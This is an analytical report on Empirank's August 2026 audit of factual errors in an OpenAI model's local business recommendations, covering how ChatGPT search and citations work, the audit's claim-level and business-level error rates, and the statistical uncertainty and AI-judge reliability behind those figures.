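# Empirank's August 2026 audit of false claims in OpenAI's business recommendations

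## How an AI assistant recommends a local business

People who once typed "plumber near me" into a search engine can now ask an assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which names a few businesses and describes each in a few sentences. In Empirank's August 2026 audit, founder James Tandy tested how accurately an OpenAI language model describes the local businesses it recommends by comparing its descriptions with evidence. According to the marketing trade site PPC Land, the evidence contradicted at least one claim about 20 of the 182 businesses. How to interpret that result depends a good deal on how the model produces its descriptions.

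### From the question to a few names

When someone asks ChatGPT for the "best electrician in Leeds", the first step is determining whether to search the web. A language model can answer using only patterns it learned in training, which is good enough for a question about Ohm's law but a poor guide to which electricians are trading in Leeds this month. A search-enabled model can look things up on the web before it answers. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on by hand. OpenAI's guide for developers who build on the same models explains that whether the model searches depends on the prompt, except in one older interface, where it always retrieves web pages before replying.

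If the model does search, it typically rewrites the user's question into one or more queries for outside search providers, reads the first results, and may then send narrower queries. In OpenAI's example, a person in San Francisco asks for good restaurants nearby. ChatGPT estimates the city from the person's internet address and searches for "top restaurants San Francisco". If that person has mentioned being vegan in an earlier chat, and the memory feature is on, the query may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". The Leeds question might become "top rated electricians Leeds" and, after a few names come back, something like "NICEIC approved electrician Leeds reviews" (NICEIC is a British body that certifies electrical contractors). So two people who type the same question can trigger different searches and get different electricians.

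OpenAI has disclosed little about who receives these queries. Fortune (2024) reported that, when ChatGPT search was new, an OpenAI vice president named Microsoft's Bing as one of the engines behind it, but the company did not name the others.

The model then reads the search results. OpenAI's developer guide lists three actions a model can take: run a search, open a page, and look for something within a page. Only its reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before replying, can do the last two. The model receives only part of what it finds. Developers can set how much material from the search results reaches it, and a standard cap limits what a single run returns, so a credential at the bottom of a long "About us" page may never reach the model.

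The model then chooses which businesses to recommend, and outsiders can see less of this step than of any other. OpenAI tells website owners that it ranks search results on multiple factors "intended to help users find relevant, reliable information", and that it doesn't guarantee anyone a place. In *Yelp is licensing its reviews to ChatGPT* (2026), a consultant describes reading the data that ChatGPT sent to a browser in Dubai on 4 July 2026, after a request for nearby pharmacies that were open. The data listed 28 businesses, each with a rating, a review count, an address, a distance in metres and a marker for whether it was open at that moment. The fields for rank and ranking score were empty. The consultant concluded that nobody who claims to know how ChatGPT orders local businesses actually knows.

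In the same test, only a "near me" request used this separate system of business records, while a request that named the city triggered an ordinary web search with a map added. This is one person's account of two queries, so it may not hold elsewhere. If it does, the model builds its answer about Leeds electricians mostly from web pages and can pick up their errors.

### Claims, praise and links

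The last step is to write. Here is an invented answer about an invented firm:

> Harrowgill Electrical is a popular choice in Headingley. It has traded since 1998, holds NICEIC approval and answers emergency calls around the clock. Customers love its friendly, no-fuss service. (Link to a trades directory.)

Parts of this recommendation are testable claims, meaning statements about a business that evidence could confirm or contradict. One is that a firm called Harrowgill Electrical works from Headingley. A company register could show when it started trading, NICEIC could confirm whether it approved the firm, and a call at three in the morning could show whether the firm answers at that hour. The recommendation's middle sentence alone contains three testable claims, so an audit has to count claims rather than sentences.

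No document could refute praise such as "popular choice" or "friendly, no-fuss service," and Empirank set such language aside before it began checking. Some phrases are harder to classify. "Customers love" is close to a claim about reviews, and if the model had written "4.8 stars from 212 reviews," a reader could have looked it up. Two careful people could sort a few phrases differently, which would slightly change the number of testable claims.

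The link is a citation, a record attached to the answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, it contains the address of a web page, the page's title, and the position in the text where the model used the page. It does not include any finding that the page supports the words beside it, though a reader is likely to take the link as a guarantee for the whole paragraph. The trades directory might list Harrowgill's address and opening hours and never mention NICEIC. Someone who clicked would land on a real page about the right firm and could easily assume that the rest of the paragraph was correct too. OpenAI warns on its help page that citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect", and it advises users to open the source and check that it supports the answer.

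A model often consults more pages than it cites. Developers can request the full list, which OpenAI distinguishes from the citations shown in the text, but a reader who sees only the finished answer cannot tell whether the claim about 1998 rests on a page the model read and did not link, or on no page at all. Empirank's audit has a similar problem, since it recorded whether a recommendation as a whole carried a citation, and one cited page does not show where each sentence came from.

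### Where the facts about a business come from

Much of the information an assistant uses comes from the business itself. A company's website and any other pages it controls are first-party sources, and they are often the only sources for details such as opening hours and services. A site can appear in ChatGPT's search results if its owner lets OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects web pages, read it. Third-party sources are pages about the business that other people run, such as directories, review sites, local newspapers and trade association membership lists.

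Listings that a business fills in and a platform publishes fall between the two. The most important is probably Google's Business Profile, the panel of hours, phone number and reviews that appears beside a firm's name in Google's search results and maps. Every business in the Dubai test carried an identifier that Google assigns to places, which suggests that the records came from Google, directly or through a reseller. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Gains Local Knowledge Panels* (2025) reports a similar observation from Brad Brewer, who changed the web address in a Google profile and saw ChatGPT update at once. Neither observer had inside knowledge, but they reached the same conclusion by different methods.

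Yelp, the American review site, also supplies OpenAI, in its case under a contract. PinMeTo's *ChatGPT gains Yelp reviews, ratings for local answers* (2026) says Yelp first disclosed an agreement in its results of 12 February 2026. Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* reported the terms of use on 23 July. Yelp licenses its reviews, ratings, photos and business details, which ChatGPT is to show inside its answers with Yelp's branding and links. OpenAI controls the design. The companies did not disclose the price, and Yelp can make similar deals with others. It has since made one with Meta, and by November its "Request a Quote" feature, which lets a customer ask a tradesperson for a price, was working inside ChatGPT, according to Edgeman's *Yelp Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026).

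Yelp's chief executive, Jeremy Stoppelman, who was selling the data at the time, told Axios that "if you want to answer local queries, you really need Yelp". Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT gains access to Yelp reviews, ratings, and photos* also calls local questions a weakness of ChatGPT, but includes no measurement. Semrush, a marketing-software company, owns the site.

It is unclear how much of Yelp's data the audited model could use, because Axios described the Yelp material as something ChatGPT would show, and Empirank captured ChatGPT's answers only weeks later, in August. In the Dubai records, the field for review text, which is what Yelp sells, was empty. Once a model can read reviews, it can turn a customer's remark that the electrician "came out on a Sunday" into a testable claim that the business offers weekend service, based only on one visit that may have been an exception.

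### What the optimization trade counts

A business that never appears in AI answers may lose customers to one that does, so some firms now specialize in getting businesses named and described well in them. This work is usually called answer engine optimization (AEO), though some practitioners prefer "generative engine optimization". Profound is one such firm. Introducing its chief executive on a podcast from the venture investor Sequoia Capital, host Sonya Huang said Profound helps companies "understand how they show up in AI search" and what to do to improve their rankings.

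Vendors usually measure a brand's visibility in AI assistants by simulation. They write a set of questions, send them to several assistants repeatedly, and record which names come back. More than 20 companies now sell some version of this service, and two of them can report materially different results for the same brand in the same week. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an advertising trade body, tried to bring order to the field on 3 August 2026 with a 36-page document called *Measuring Visibility in the AI Era*, which PPC Land describes in detail.

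The IAB arranges its measures in four levels. Presence is whether the brand appears in an answer, prominence is where it appears, portrayal is how the answer describes it, and persuasion is whether anyone acts on the answer. The IAB calls the mention rate, a measure of presence, the most fundamental. It is the share of collected answers that name the brand. If a vendor collects 200 answers about electricians in Leeds and 30 name Harrowgill, Harrowgill's mention rate is 15%, even if all 30 credit the firm with an approval it does not have.

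The IAB addresses accuracy at the third level, where it separates hallucinations from factual inaccuracies. A hallucination is something the model made up, with no basis in any source or with a real source that does not support it. A factual inaccuracy is wrong information that the model repeated correctly from a source. For example, a claim that Harrowgill has NICEIC approval is a hallucination if it never had approval and no page ever suggested it did. The claim is a factual inaccuracy if an old directory entry still lists an approval that lapsed years ago. The IAB wants vendors to report the two separately because a business can get a directory entry corrected but can do little about a model that invents things. Caroline Giegerich, who led the work at the IAB, said in an interview for AdExchanger's *IAB's New Advice On How To Measure AI Search Visibility* that factual inaccuracies "would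 be the thing that would keep me up at night".

The IAB would judge accuracy against facts that the brand itself must supply. This works for the price of a running shoe, but it is a weak test of a tradesperson's credentials, because a firm that falsely advertises an approval would also supply the facts used to check it.

Trackers mostly check only for a business's name, presumably in large part because checking claims takes much more work. A program can quickly find "Harrowgill" in a thousand answers, but checking what each answer claims about Harrowgill means gathering evidence for every claim, and much of that evidence is not public. In its document, the IAB asks every vendor to state whether its tool can tell an accurate mention from a hallucinated or mistaken one. This indirectly supports the view that few vendors check accuracy, since there would be little reason to ask if every tool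 could do it, but the IAB does not count how many can. The marketing agency Seer Interactive tells prospective clients that most monitoring tools do not account for the accuracy of a model's information about a brand, but it is also offering to do that work itself.

Fortune (2026) reported that a firm, AIVO Standard, found that AI models could not reliably answer questions about the cybersecurity certifications of Ramp, a financial technology company. The firm argued that in some cases this was likely to nudge buyers towards larger, better-documented rivals even when the younger company met the same standards.

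Empirank also sells AEO, so it stood to gain from finding errors. Tandy closed the August study with the line "Visibility without factual control is an incomplete AEO result." A business owner who accepts that has a reason to pay for more than a count of mentions.

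## What Empirank tested and what it found

Empirank published the audit, numbered AIV-009, on 18 August 2026. Tandy emailed it to PPC Land six days later, and the audit figures below come from the resulting article, PPC Land's *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* (2026). Two more accounts appeared on 25 August. Fernandez (2026), in *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim*, went through the results for Relevant Audience, the marketing agency he runs. The Russian advertising site Sostav.ru ran a short item, *В рекомендациях OpenAI нашли недостоверную информацию о каждой девятой компании* (2026), whose title means roughly "False information about one company in nine found in OpenAI's recommendations". The numbers in all three agree, but this is weak corroboration because they all come from Empirank.

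### From 3,000 businesses to 1,257 claims

Empirank began with a pool of 3,000 businesses. In August it collected and saved a search-enabled OpenAI model's answers to local queries, then kept only the businesses the model had recommended. Every later check used the same saved text, whereas a new search the next day might have returned different names.

Empirank then dropped nine recommendations because it could not be sure which business each one referred to. Suppose two firms are called Harrowgill Electrical, one in Leeds and one in Bradford, and only the Leeds firm has NICEIC approval. A checker who looked up the Bradford firm by mistake would mark a true claim of approval as false. Dropping such cases before judging any claims avoids that mistake, but it also removes the recommendations most likely to confuse a customer.

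That left 182 businesses. If the nine dropped recommendations were for nine different firms, the model had recommended 191 of the 3,000, or about 6%. PPC Land does not explain how Empirank chose the pool, or what it did when the model recommended a firm outside it. The results cover only businesses the model recommended, not what it would write about the other 2,800 or so if someone asked about them by name.

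The 182 recommendations contained 1,515 statements. Empirank set aside 258 as description or praise and kept 1,257 testable claims. Excluding them had little effect on the error rate, which would have been 1.6% instead of 1.9% if Empirank had kept all 258 and counted none as wrong.

### The labels and the results

Each testable claim received one label. A fifth label, "outdated", was available, but Empirank did not apply it to any claim.

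| Label | What the reviewed evidence did | Claims | Share of 1,257 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed correct | Directly supported the claim | 749 | 59.6% |
| Unsupported | Neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim | 479 | 38.1% |
| Incorrect | Contradicted the claim | 24 | 1.9% |
| Ambiguous | Did not allow a reliable decision, or the claim's wording did not | 5 | 0.4% |
| Outdated | Presumably, showed that the claim had once been true | 0 | 0% |

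For example, the claim that Harrowgill has traded since 1998 is correct if the company register gives that year and incorrect if the register gives 2011. If no source gives a starting date, the claim is unsupported. A claim that Harrowgill "has long covered the Headingley area" might be ambiguous, since people could disagree about what "long" and "area" mean.

Empirank labeled no claims outdated, which is a little surprising because opening hours change and approvals lapse. One possible explanation is that this label requires more evidence than the others, since a checker has to show both that a claim was once true and that it no longer is. A checker who finds only the current facts would call the same claim incorrect. So some of the 24 incorrect claims may be old facts that the model repeated from a stale page, while others may be made up. Empirank's labels do not separate the two, although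 the IAB would have vendors do so.

The accounts are also vague about what counted as evidence. PPC Land describes an unconfirmed certification as one that "no accessible page documents", which suggests that the checkers read web pages and did not phone anyone. If so, they could check whether Harrowgill answers calls at all hours only if somebody had written about it. It is also unclear whether a company's own website was enough to confirm a claim. If it was, "confirmed correct" sometimes means only that the model accurately repeated the company's claims about itself.

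On average, a recommendation contained about seven testable claims. Empirank confirmed about four and could not settle two or three. Incorrect claims were much rarer. Empirank found 24 across 20 businesses, so at least 16 of those businesses had exactly one.

The audit's two main findings were that 1.9% of all testable claims were incorrect (the claim-level rate) and that 11.0% of businesses had at least one incorrect claim (the business-level rate). Tandy's argument depends on the gap between these rates. An agency looks after named clients, and a client with an incorrect claim in its description has a problem even if the other 1,256 claims in the data are correct.

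Five of the 182 businesses (2.7%) had at least one error that Empirank classed as high-severity. PPC Land does not say how Empirank defined the term. Empirank may have used criteria similar to those in its advice to agencies, where it treats errors about location, availability, credentials, services and branches as the most likely to change what a customer does.

Empirank also calculated accuracy for only the 773 claims that the evidence either confirmed or contradicted, and 96.9% of them were correct. Empirank found that figure reassuring but did not use it as the main result because it leaves out every unsupported claim.

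### Why Empirank keeps unsupported claims apart from errors

Adding the 479 unsupported claims to the 24 incorrect ones would give an "inaccuracy rate" of 40%. Empirank rejected this figure because it would overstate how often the model is wrong. It also said the two problems need different remedies, since a business with an incorrect claim needs a correction, while one with an unsupported claim needs better public evidence about itself. Tandy told PPC Land by email that "unsupported does not mean false" and described the 479 claims as a limit of the research, not an accusation against the model.

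A claim labeled unsupported may be true or false. It may be true but undocumented, as when a small electrical business answers calls at night but has never said so online. It may be documented somewhere the checkers did not look. Or the model may have made it up.

Many invented claims would probably fall into this category, because web pages seldom list what is untrue of a company. If the model wrongly wrote that Harrowgill opens on Sundays, a page listing its hours as Monday to Friday would contradict the claim. If the model wrongly wrote that Harrowgill is a family business, Empirank would probably find nothing to contradict it, since few companies say they are not family-run. The 24 incorrect claims are therefore best understood as the errors Empirank could catch.

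Fernandez goes further than Tandy, writing that the reason so many claims could not be checked "sits with the businesses at least as often as with the model". He may be right, as plenty of small firms publish very little about themselves. But the published results do not show why each claim went unresolved, so they cannot support his comparison. Fernandez's agency and Empirank both sell help improving what a business publishes, which gives them a commercial interest in this explanation.

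### Which claims Empirank could confirm

Empirank also compared several groups of claims by the share it could confirm. A low share can reflect missing evidence, errors or both.

| Group | Claims | Confirmed correct |
|---|---|---|
| Identity claims | 182 | 99.5% |
| Accreditation claims | 26 | 19.2% |
| Recommendations with a citation (170 businesses) | 1,199 | 59.9% |
| Recommendations without a citation (12 businesses) | 58 | 53.4% |
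| First-party sources only | 105 | 75.2% |
| Third-party sources only | 1,064 | 57.5% |

An identity claim concerns which business the model is recommending. Empirank confirmed 181 of the 182 identity claims, but it had already removed the nine recommendations whose identity it could not settle, so a score near 100% was almost guaranteed. If it had kept those nine and counted them as unconfirmed, the score would have been about 95%.

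Identity claims also raise the overall confirmation rate, because they make up about one in seven of the testable claims and nearly all of them are correct. Of the other 1,075 claims, Empirank confirmed 568, or 53%. That figure is more relevant to a customer who already knows which firm the model is referring to and wants to know what the firm does, when it opens or how long it has traded.

Empirank confirmed only five of 26 accreditation claims, which credit a business with a licence, certificate, membership or similar credential. It attributes this mostly to missing evidence. PPC Land notes that such credentials often appear only in membership registries or association directories, or are not public. Neither Empirank nor PPC Land reports how many of the other 21 claims were incorrect.

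The figure for the accreditation group is low because the claims lacked evidence, not because they were disproved, as the text of the Sostav.ru item correctly explains. But the item's subheading says that most of the errors were in "information about companies", which is also its name for that group. Someone who read only the subheading would think that the model usually gets credentials wrong, which Empirank did not find.

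Only 21 accreditation claims were unconfirmed, so they make up at most 21 of the 479 unsupported claims in the audit. The rest may have been about services, opening hours or company history, but the accounts give no breakdown. An owner who published every certificate the firm holds might therefore confirm or disprove only a small part of what the model says about it.

#### Citations and sources

Empirank confirmed claims a little more often in recommendations that had a citation (59.9%) than in those that did not (53.4%). It calls the gap descriptive, not causal, because it recorded citations for each recommendation rather than each claim, and because only 12 businesses had none. Four more confirmed claims among those 12 would have closed the gap.

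The mix of claims affects this comparison too. Recommendations without a citation were shorter, with about five testable claims each, compared with seven in the others. If every recommendation contained one identity claim, as seems likely from the totals, these claims made up a larger share of the uncited group and raised its score, because they were nearly always correct. Excluding them would widen the gap to 10–12 percentage points. The comparison is still with only 12 businesses, so it does little more than justify repeating the test with a larger group.

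The difference was larger when claims were split by source. Empirank confirmed 75.2% of claims that had only first-party sources, such as the company's own website, and 57.5% of those that had only third-party sources, such as directories. PPC Land describes these claims as "supported" by one kind of source or the other, which presumably refers to the kind of page the model cited. It cannot mean "confirmed", since about a quarter of the first-party claims were not.

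Empirank noted that the two groups differ in size and content, and it did not present the result as proof that businesses should invest in their own websites, even though it sells AEO. Another reason for caution is that a company's website may have been both the model's source and the checkers' evidence. If Harrowgill's site says it has traded since 1998, the model repeats the date, and a checker confirms it from the same page, the match shows only that the model copied the date correctly, not that the date is true.

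About 85% of all testable claims rested only on third-party material, so the model's descriptions of these businesses depended heavily on pages the businesses did not control. The two groups together contain 30 fewer claims than the total for recommendations with a citation. If those 30 had both kinds of source, the published percentages imply that Empirank confirmed 27 of them, or 90%. Claims are plausibly easier to confirm when a company and an outside source both make them, but 30 claims cover only about four businesses.

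### Checking by AI agents

Empirank lists its use of AI agents, rather than people, for quality control as one of the audit's limits. These agents are language models that work through a task in several steps, such as finding pages about a business and comparing them with a claim.

Automation probably explains how Empirank finished so quickly. It collected the answers in August and published on the 18th, which left at most two and a half weeks to sort 1,515 statements, gather evidence and label 1,257 claims. PPC Land calls the agents independent but does not say what they were independent of, which models they used, how often they disagreed or whether a person or another program assigned the original labels.

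These details matter because the audit found only 24 incorrect claims. If one in a hundred of the final labels were wrong, about 13 claims would be mislabeled, more than half the number found incorrect. AI checkers might also confirm a false claim by relying on the same mistaken directory as the audited model. A person could have rechecked all 24 incorrect claims and a sample of the confirmed ones in a day or two, but neither account mentions anyone doing so.

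### What the published accounts leave out

Empirank says that its results come from one OpenAI configuration at one time and may differ for other models, interfaces or dates. But the accounts of the audit do not name the model, so readers can't tell which configuration it tested. Differences between models can be large even within one company. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, in 2025 tests on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing turned on, 4.5% of claims from gpt-5-thinking were incorrect, against 12.9% from the older GPT-4o. Those models are now out of date, and the tests covered many kinds of questions, but a reader would still want to know whether Empirank used OpenAI's strongest model or a cheaper one.

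Empirank's report also omits the queries. "Best electrician in Leeds" lets the model describe whatever it can find, while "which Leeds electricians are NICEIC approved?" pushes it to make claims about credentials. A different set of questions could therefore have produced many more than 26 accreditation claims. Some firms in this market disclose more. VOYGR, which is building a tool to verify the businesses that AI models recommend, names the models it tested in its *LLM Local Search Benchmark* and offers readers all 345 prompts.

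Fernandez, who writes for marketers in Thailand, notes that the study does not name the countries or languages it covered. He warns his readers not to present 11% as a Thai error rate. The same caution applies to other countries, because the amount of public evidence about a small business varies by place. For example, a checker can look up a British company's date of incorporation online for free, but may have no equivalent source for a sole trader.

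Neither PPC Land nor Fernandez quotes any of the 24 incorrect claims, including those Empirank considered high-severity, so the typical error could be anything from a wrong unit number on an industrial estate to a gas safety registration that the firm never held.

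## What the 11% and 1.9% figures can and cannot show

The accounts of Empirank's audit give counts and percentages but no margins of error. They also do not show how much the result depends on choices such as dropping nine recommendations. The calculations below use the published counts but are not Empirank's.

### Why 1.9% of claims becomes 11% of businesses

The business-level rate (11%) is higher than the claim-level rate (1.9%) mostly because the model made several claims about each business, and one incorrect claim is enough to count the business. The model made 1,257 testable claims about 182 businesses, an average of 6.9 each. If each claim independently has a 1.9% chance of being wrong, the chance that all the claims about one business are right is 0.981 to the power of 6.9, or 87.5%. The remaining 12.5% of businesses, about 23 of the 182, would have at least one incorrect claim,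 compared with the 20 that Empirank found.

Anyone who knew the claim-level rate and the length of the descriptions could have predicted the business-level rate fairly well. The business-level rate could not have been much higher than 11%, because 24 errors can affect at most 24 businesses (13.2%).

The errors seem slightly clustered. If 24 errors were spread at random over 182 descriptions of equal length, they would affect 20 or fewer businesses only about 4% of the time. One stale directory page with an old address and old opening hours could produce two errors in the same description. But some descriptions were presumably longer and so had more room for errors, which may fully explain the clustering.

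The business-level rate also depends on how much the model writes. At an error rate of 1.9% per claim, 5.6% of businesses would have an error if each description made three claims, and 25% would if each made 15. A model that wrote longer descriptions would look worse by this measure even if its claims were just as accurate, so comparing business-level rates means little unless both studies report the number of claims per business.

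Neither rate is the chance that an answer a customer receives contains an error. Fernandez warns against treating 11% as a per-answer rate, and the per-answer rate is probably higher because one answer usually names several businesses. If each business had an independent 11% chance of an incorrect claim, about 30% of answers naming three businesses would contain at least one, as would about 44% of answers naming five. The accounts do not say how many businesses a typical answer named.

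### How much could be luck

If Empirank had collected another 182 recommendations of the same kind, it would probably not have found exactly 20 businesses with errors. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. Over many repeated samples, 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate. The table uses Wilson's formula, which works well for small percentages.

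| Finding | Count | Published rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses with an incorrect claim | 20 of 182 | 11.0% | 7.2% to 16.4% |
| Businesses with a high-severity error | 5 of 182 | 2.7% | 1.2% to 6.3% |
| Incorrect claims | 24 of 1,257 | 1.9% | 1.3% to 2.8% |
| Accreditation claims confirmed | 5 of 26 | 19.2% | 8.5% to 37.9% |

The 11% figure, or one in nine, could be as low as one in 14 or as high as one in six. The interval for incorrect claims is slightly too narrow because the formula treats all 1,257 claims as independent, even though claims about the same business are related.

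The comparison between recommendations with and without a citation is weaker still. Empirank's percentages correspond to 718 confirmed claims out of 1,199 in the cited group and 31 out of 58 in the uncited group. If citations made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 7 percentage points in favour of the uncited group to 20 points in favour of the cited group. Excluding identity claims widens the gap, but chance would still produce one that large at least one time in ten.

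The gap between first-party and third-party sources (75.2% against 57.5%) is harder to attribute to chance. If each claim counts separately, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tries. But Empirank recorded citations for whole recommendations, and if it did the same with sources, the 105 first-party claims cover only about 15 businesses.

All these intervals account only for the uncertainty from which businesses happened to be sampled. They assume that Empirank labeled every claim correctly and that no unsupported claim was false.

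### If some of the unsupported claims are false

The 1.9% rate counts only the errors Empirank could demonstrate, so none of the 479 unsupported claims count as errors. The table below shows what happens if some of them are false. Its last column assumes that the extra errors are spread randomly across businesses.

| Unsupported claims that are false | False claims in all | Claim-level rate | Businesses affected |
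|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 1.9% | 20 (11%) |
| 3.1% | 39 | 3.1% | about 33 (18%) |
| 10% | 72 | 5.7% | about 58 (32%) |
| All | 503 | 40.0% | about 170 (94%) |

The error rate among the unsupported claims may well be higher than 3.1%, the rate among the 773 claims that the evidence either confirmed or contradicted. Evidence can settle a claim only when somebody has published the relevant fact, and the model could have drawn on that publication too. It had less information to draw on for claims about which nobody has published anything.

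The checkers may have missed evidence for some of the unsupported claims. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of the numbers in research papers written by AI agents, a strict rule-based program certified only about half of the claims that human readers had traced to evidence, and most of the claims it did not certify were in fact supported. The paper concludes, "Non-verification is not evidence of falsehood", which is nearly what Tandy told PPC Land. But people found the evidence in that study, whereas nobody may ever have written down whether Harrowgill Electrical answers its phone at three in the morning.

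The business-level rate depends much more than the claim-level rate on how many of the unsupported claims are false. If one in ten is false, the claim-level rate is still under 6%, but nearly a third of the businesses have a false claim in their description. The audit therefore leaves the most doubt about the business-level rate, which Tandy considers the most useful measure for agencies.

Empirank could reduce that doubt by phoning the businesses. If it checked a random 100 of the 479 claims this way and found five to be false, the 95% interval for the whole group would be about 2% to 11%. However, an owner who exaggerates a credential on a website may also exaggerate it on the phone.

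### What the sample could not catch

The audit could not detect invented businesses, because Empirank kept only recommendations of businesses on its list. If the model had recommended a nonexistent firm called "Aire Valley Sparks", the name would not have been among the 3,000 in the pool, so the checkers would never have seen the recommendation. The 11% therefore excludes an error that a customer might consider the worst of all. To find invented businesses, a researcher has to start from the names in the answers and look each one up, for example in an official register.

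The 11% also leaves out nine recommendations that Empirank could not safely match to one business. Some may have been harmless cases of two firms sharing a name. In others the model may have combined two firms' details, for example by giving the Leeds Harrowgill the phone number of the Bradford one. With these nine included, the rate would be between 10.5% (20 of 191 businesses) if none were errors and 15.2% (29 of 191) if all were.

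Identity claims also dilute the error rate, if only slightly. Without them the share of incorrect claims rises from 1.9% to 2.1% or 2.2%. (The accounts do not say whether the one identity claim that Empirank failed to confirm was incorrect or merely unsupported.)

The 182 recommended businesses also probably have more written about them than the rest of the pool, because a search-enabled model is more likely to recommend a business it can find something about. A recount would not fix this bias. For a firm with a one-page website and two reviews, the share of unsupported claims could be a good deal higher, and perhaps the share of incorrect ones too.

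### How many errors the checkers may have added or missed

Rare errors are hard to count with an imperfect checker. If Empirank's AI agents marked 1% of correct claims as incorrect, about 12 of the 24 reported errors would be false alarms.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out the general case in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. When most answers are correct, an AI judge has more chances to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one, so its raw count tends to understate accuracy; when most answers are wrong, the count tends to overstate it. In their example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so its count overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when true accuracy is above 75%.

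Their correction is easy to turn around so that it applies to errors:

> true error rate = (observed error rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

If Empirank's agents wrongly flagged 1% of accurate claims and missed 10% of real errors, the true claim-level error rate would be about 1.0%, or 13 claims instead of 24. At that false-alarm rate, the agents would have to miss about half of all real errors for the true count to be 24. If they raised no false alarms but missed a third of real errors, there would be 36 real errors.

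The formula requires both rates, which Lee and colleagues estimate by having people label a separate set of answers. None of the accounts of the audit mentions such a set. Using rates from another study is risky because the division magnifies any mismatch. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that such a mismatch can severely amplify the bias when the judge is weak, and it cites earlier work in which the corrected estimate had a larger average error than the raw one.

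Other studies can give a sense of how often people agree with an AI judge's verdicts. The closest match is *LLMpedia* (2026), in which a language model wrote encyclopedia text and an AI judge sorted its claims into supported, refuted and insufficient evidence. People who reviewed the verdicts agreed with "refuted" least often, in 81.8% of 33 cases that used Wikipedia and 70% of 10 that used other web pages. They agreed with the other verdicts about 88% to 94% of the time. If reviewers agreed at similar rates that Empirank's 24 incorrect claims were wrong, 17 to 20 would remain.

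An AI judge can raise false alarms by treating a source that doesn't mention a claim as contradicting it. For example, a checker might find a directory page that lists Harrowgill's services without mentioning NICEIC and conclude that the claim of approval is false, when the correct label is "unsupported". *LLMpedia* guards against this with a rule and with a program that looks for phrases such as "does not mention" in the judge's explanations. The program changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient". Nobody has reported whether Empirank had a similar safeguard, and its result depends heavily on distinguishing false claims from unsupported ones.

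Two studies of a slightly different task, telling supported claims from unsupported ones, found false-positive rates of several percent. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two AI judges missed at most one of 46 claims that a human annotator considered unsupported, but wrongly flagged three to five of the 55 that the annotator considered supported. Another annotator was more lenient and accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had flagged. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares an automated checker with people on 1,000 claims and lists a false-positive rate of 4.1%. Its numbers need some caution because it lists a miss rate of 5.7%, while its recall of 91.4% implies 8.6%.

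Empirank's agents cannot have wrongly labelled sound claims "incorrect" as often as 4.1% of the time. That rate would have produced about 50 false alarms, and the audit found only 24 incorrect claims in total. The false-alarm rate was therefore at most roughly 2%. If it was close to that, most of the claims labelled incorrect were actually sound.

The agents may also have confirmed too many claims. In *Beyond fabrication*, an AI verifier recognized nearly every claim that had traceable evidence, but about one in nine of the claims it accepted had none. If the same were true of Empirank's 749 confirmed claims, about 82 would lack traceable evidence, and most of those would presumably move to "unsupported". Across four labels, the verifier's agreement with people was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human annotators reached 0.89 with each other. The paper recommends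 using AI to sort claims for human review and leaving the final verdicts to people.

A human check of the 24 claims marked incorrect would identify any false alarms. Missed errors are much harder to rule out. If a person rechecked a random 100 of the 749 confirmed claims and found nothing wrong, about 20 false ones could plausibly remain among the rest. After 300 clean checks, about five could remain.

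### What a second run might have found

Empirank collected one set of answers, and a second set would have named other businesses. The best-known evidence for this comes from Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, an audience-research company, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe, which sells AI tracking. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, their volunteers ran 12 prompts a total of 2,961 times in November and December 2025. They ran each prompt 60 to 100 times on each of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, with their usual settings.

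ChatGPT and Google each returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time. In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), a recorded talk, Fishkin said that a person would have to ask Google's AI 124 times to get the same list twice, and 1,429 times to get it twice in the same order.

One of the 12 prompts was about local businesses, and it asked for Volvo dealerships in Los Angeles. Fishkin counted 11 there, and the AI tools named only nine of them across all the runs. The lists still varied, but far less than those of science-fiction novels, for which Google alone produced more than 200 titles. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* concludes that smaller markets give more stable answers. Electricians in Leeds are a local market but not a tiny one, so lists of them probably vary more than lists of the Volvo dealers.

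Fishkin concluded that a brand's position in a list is meaningless, but that the share of answers mentioning it is a reasonable measure. City of Hope, a cancer hospital, appeared in 69 of 71 ChatGPT answers but came first in only about a third of them. This conclusion suits Gumshoe, but Fishkin disclosed the partnership, said he had expected to find that tracking was pointless, and published the raw data. SparkToro also had some stake in the result, since it had released a feature that suggests prompts for tracking tools the night before the talk. Fishkin called the study relatively small.

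The effect of wording the same question differently is less clear. SparkToro had 142 people write their own requests for headphones for a relative who travels, and almost no two were alike. Even so, Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), by Jack, Lehman and two colleagues at a company called Unusual, reports a less reassuring result from about 12,000 runs on OpenAI and Anthropic models. It measures the overlap between two lists as the number of names they share divided by the number of different names across both, so two lists of three electricians with two in common would score 0.5. Repeating the same prompt gave an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61. Cosmetic edits, such as changing "best" to "top", lowered it to 0.29.

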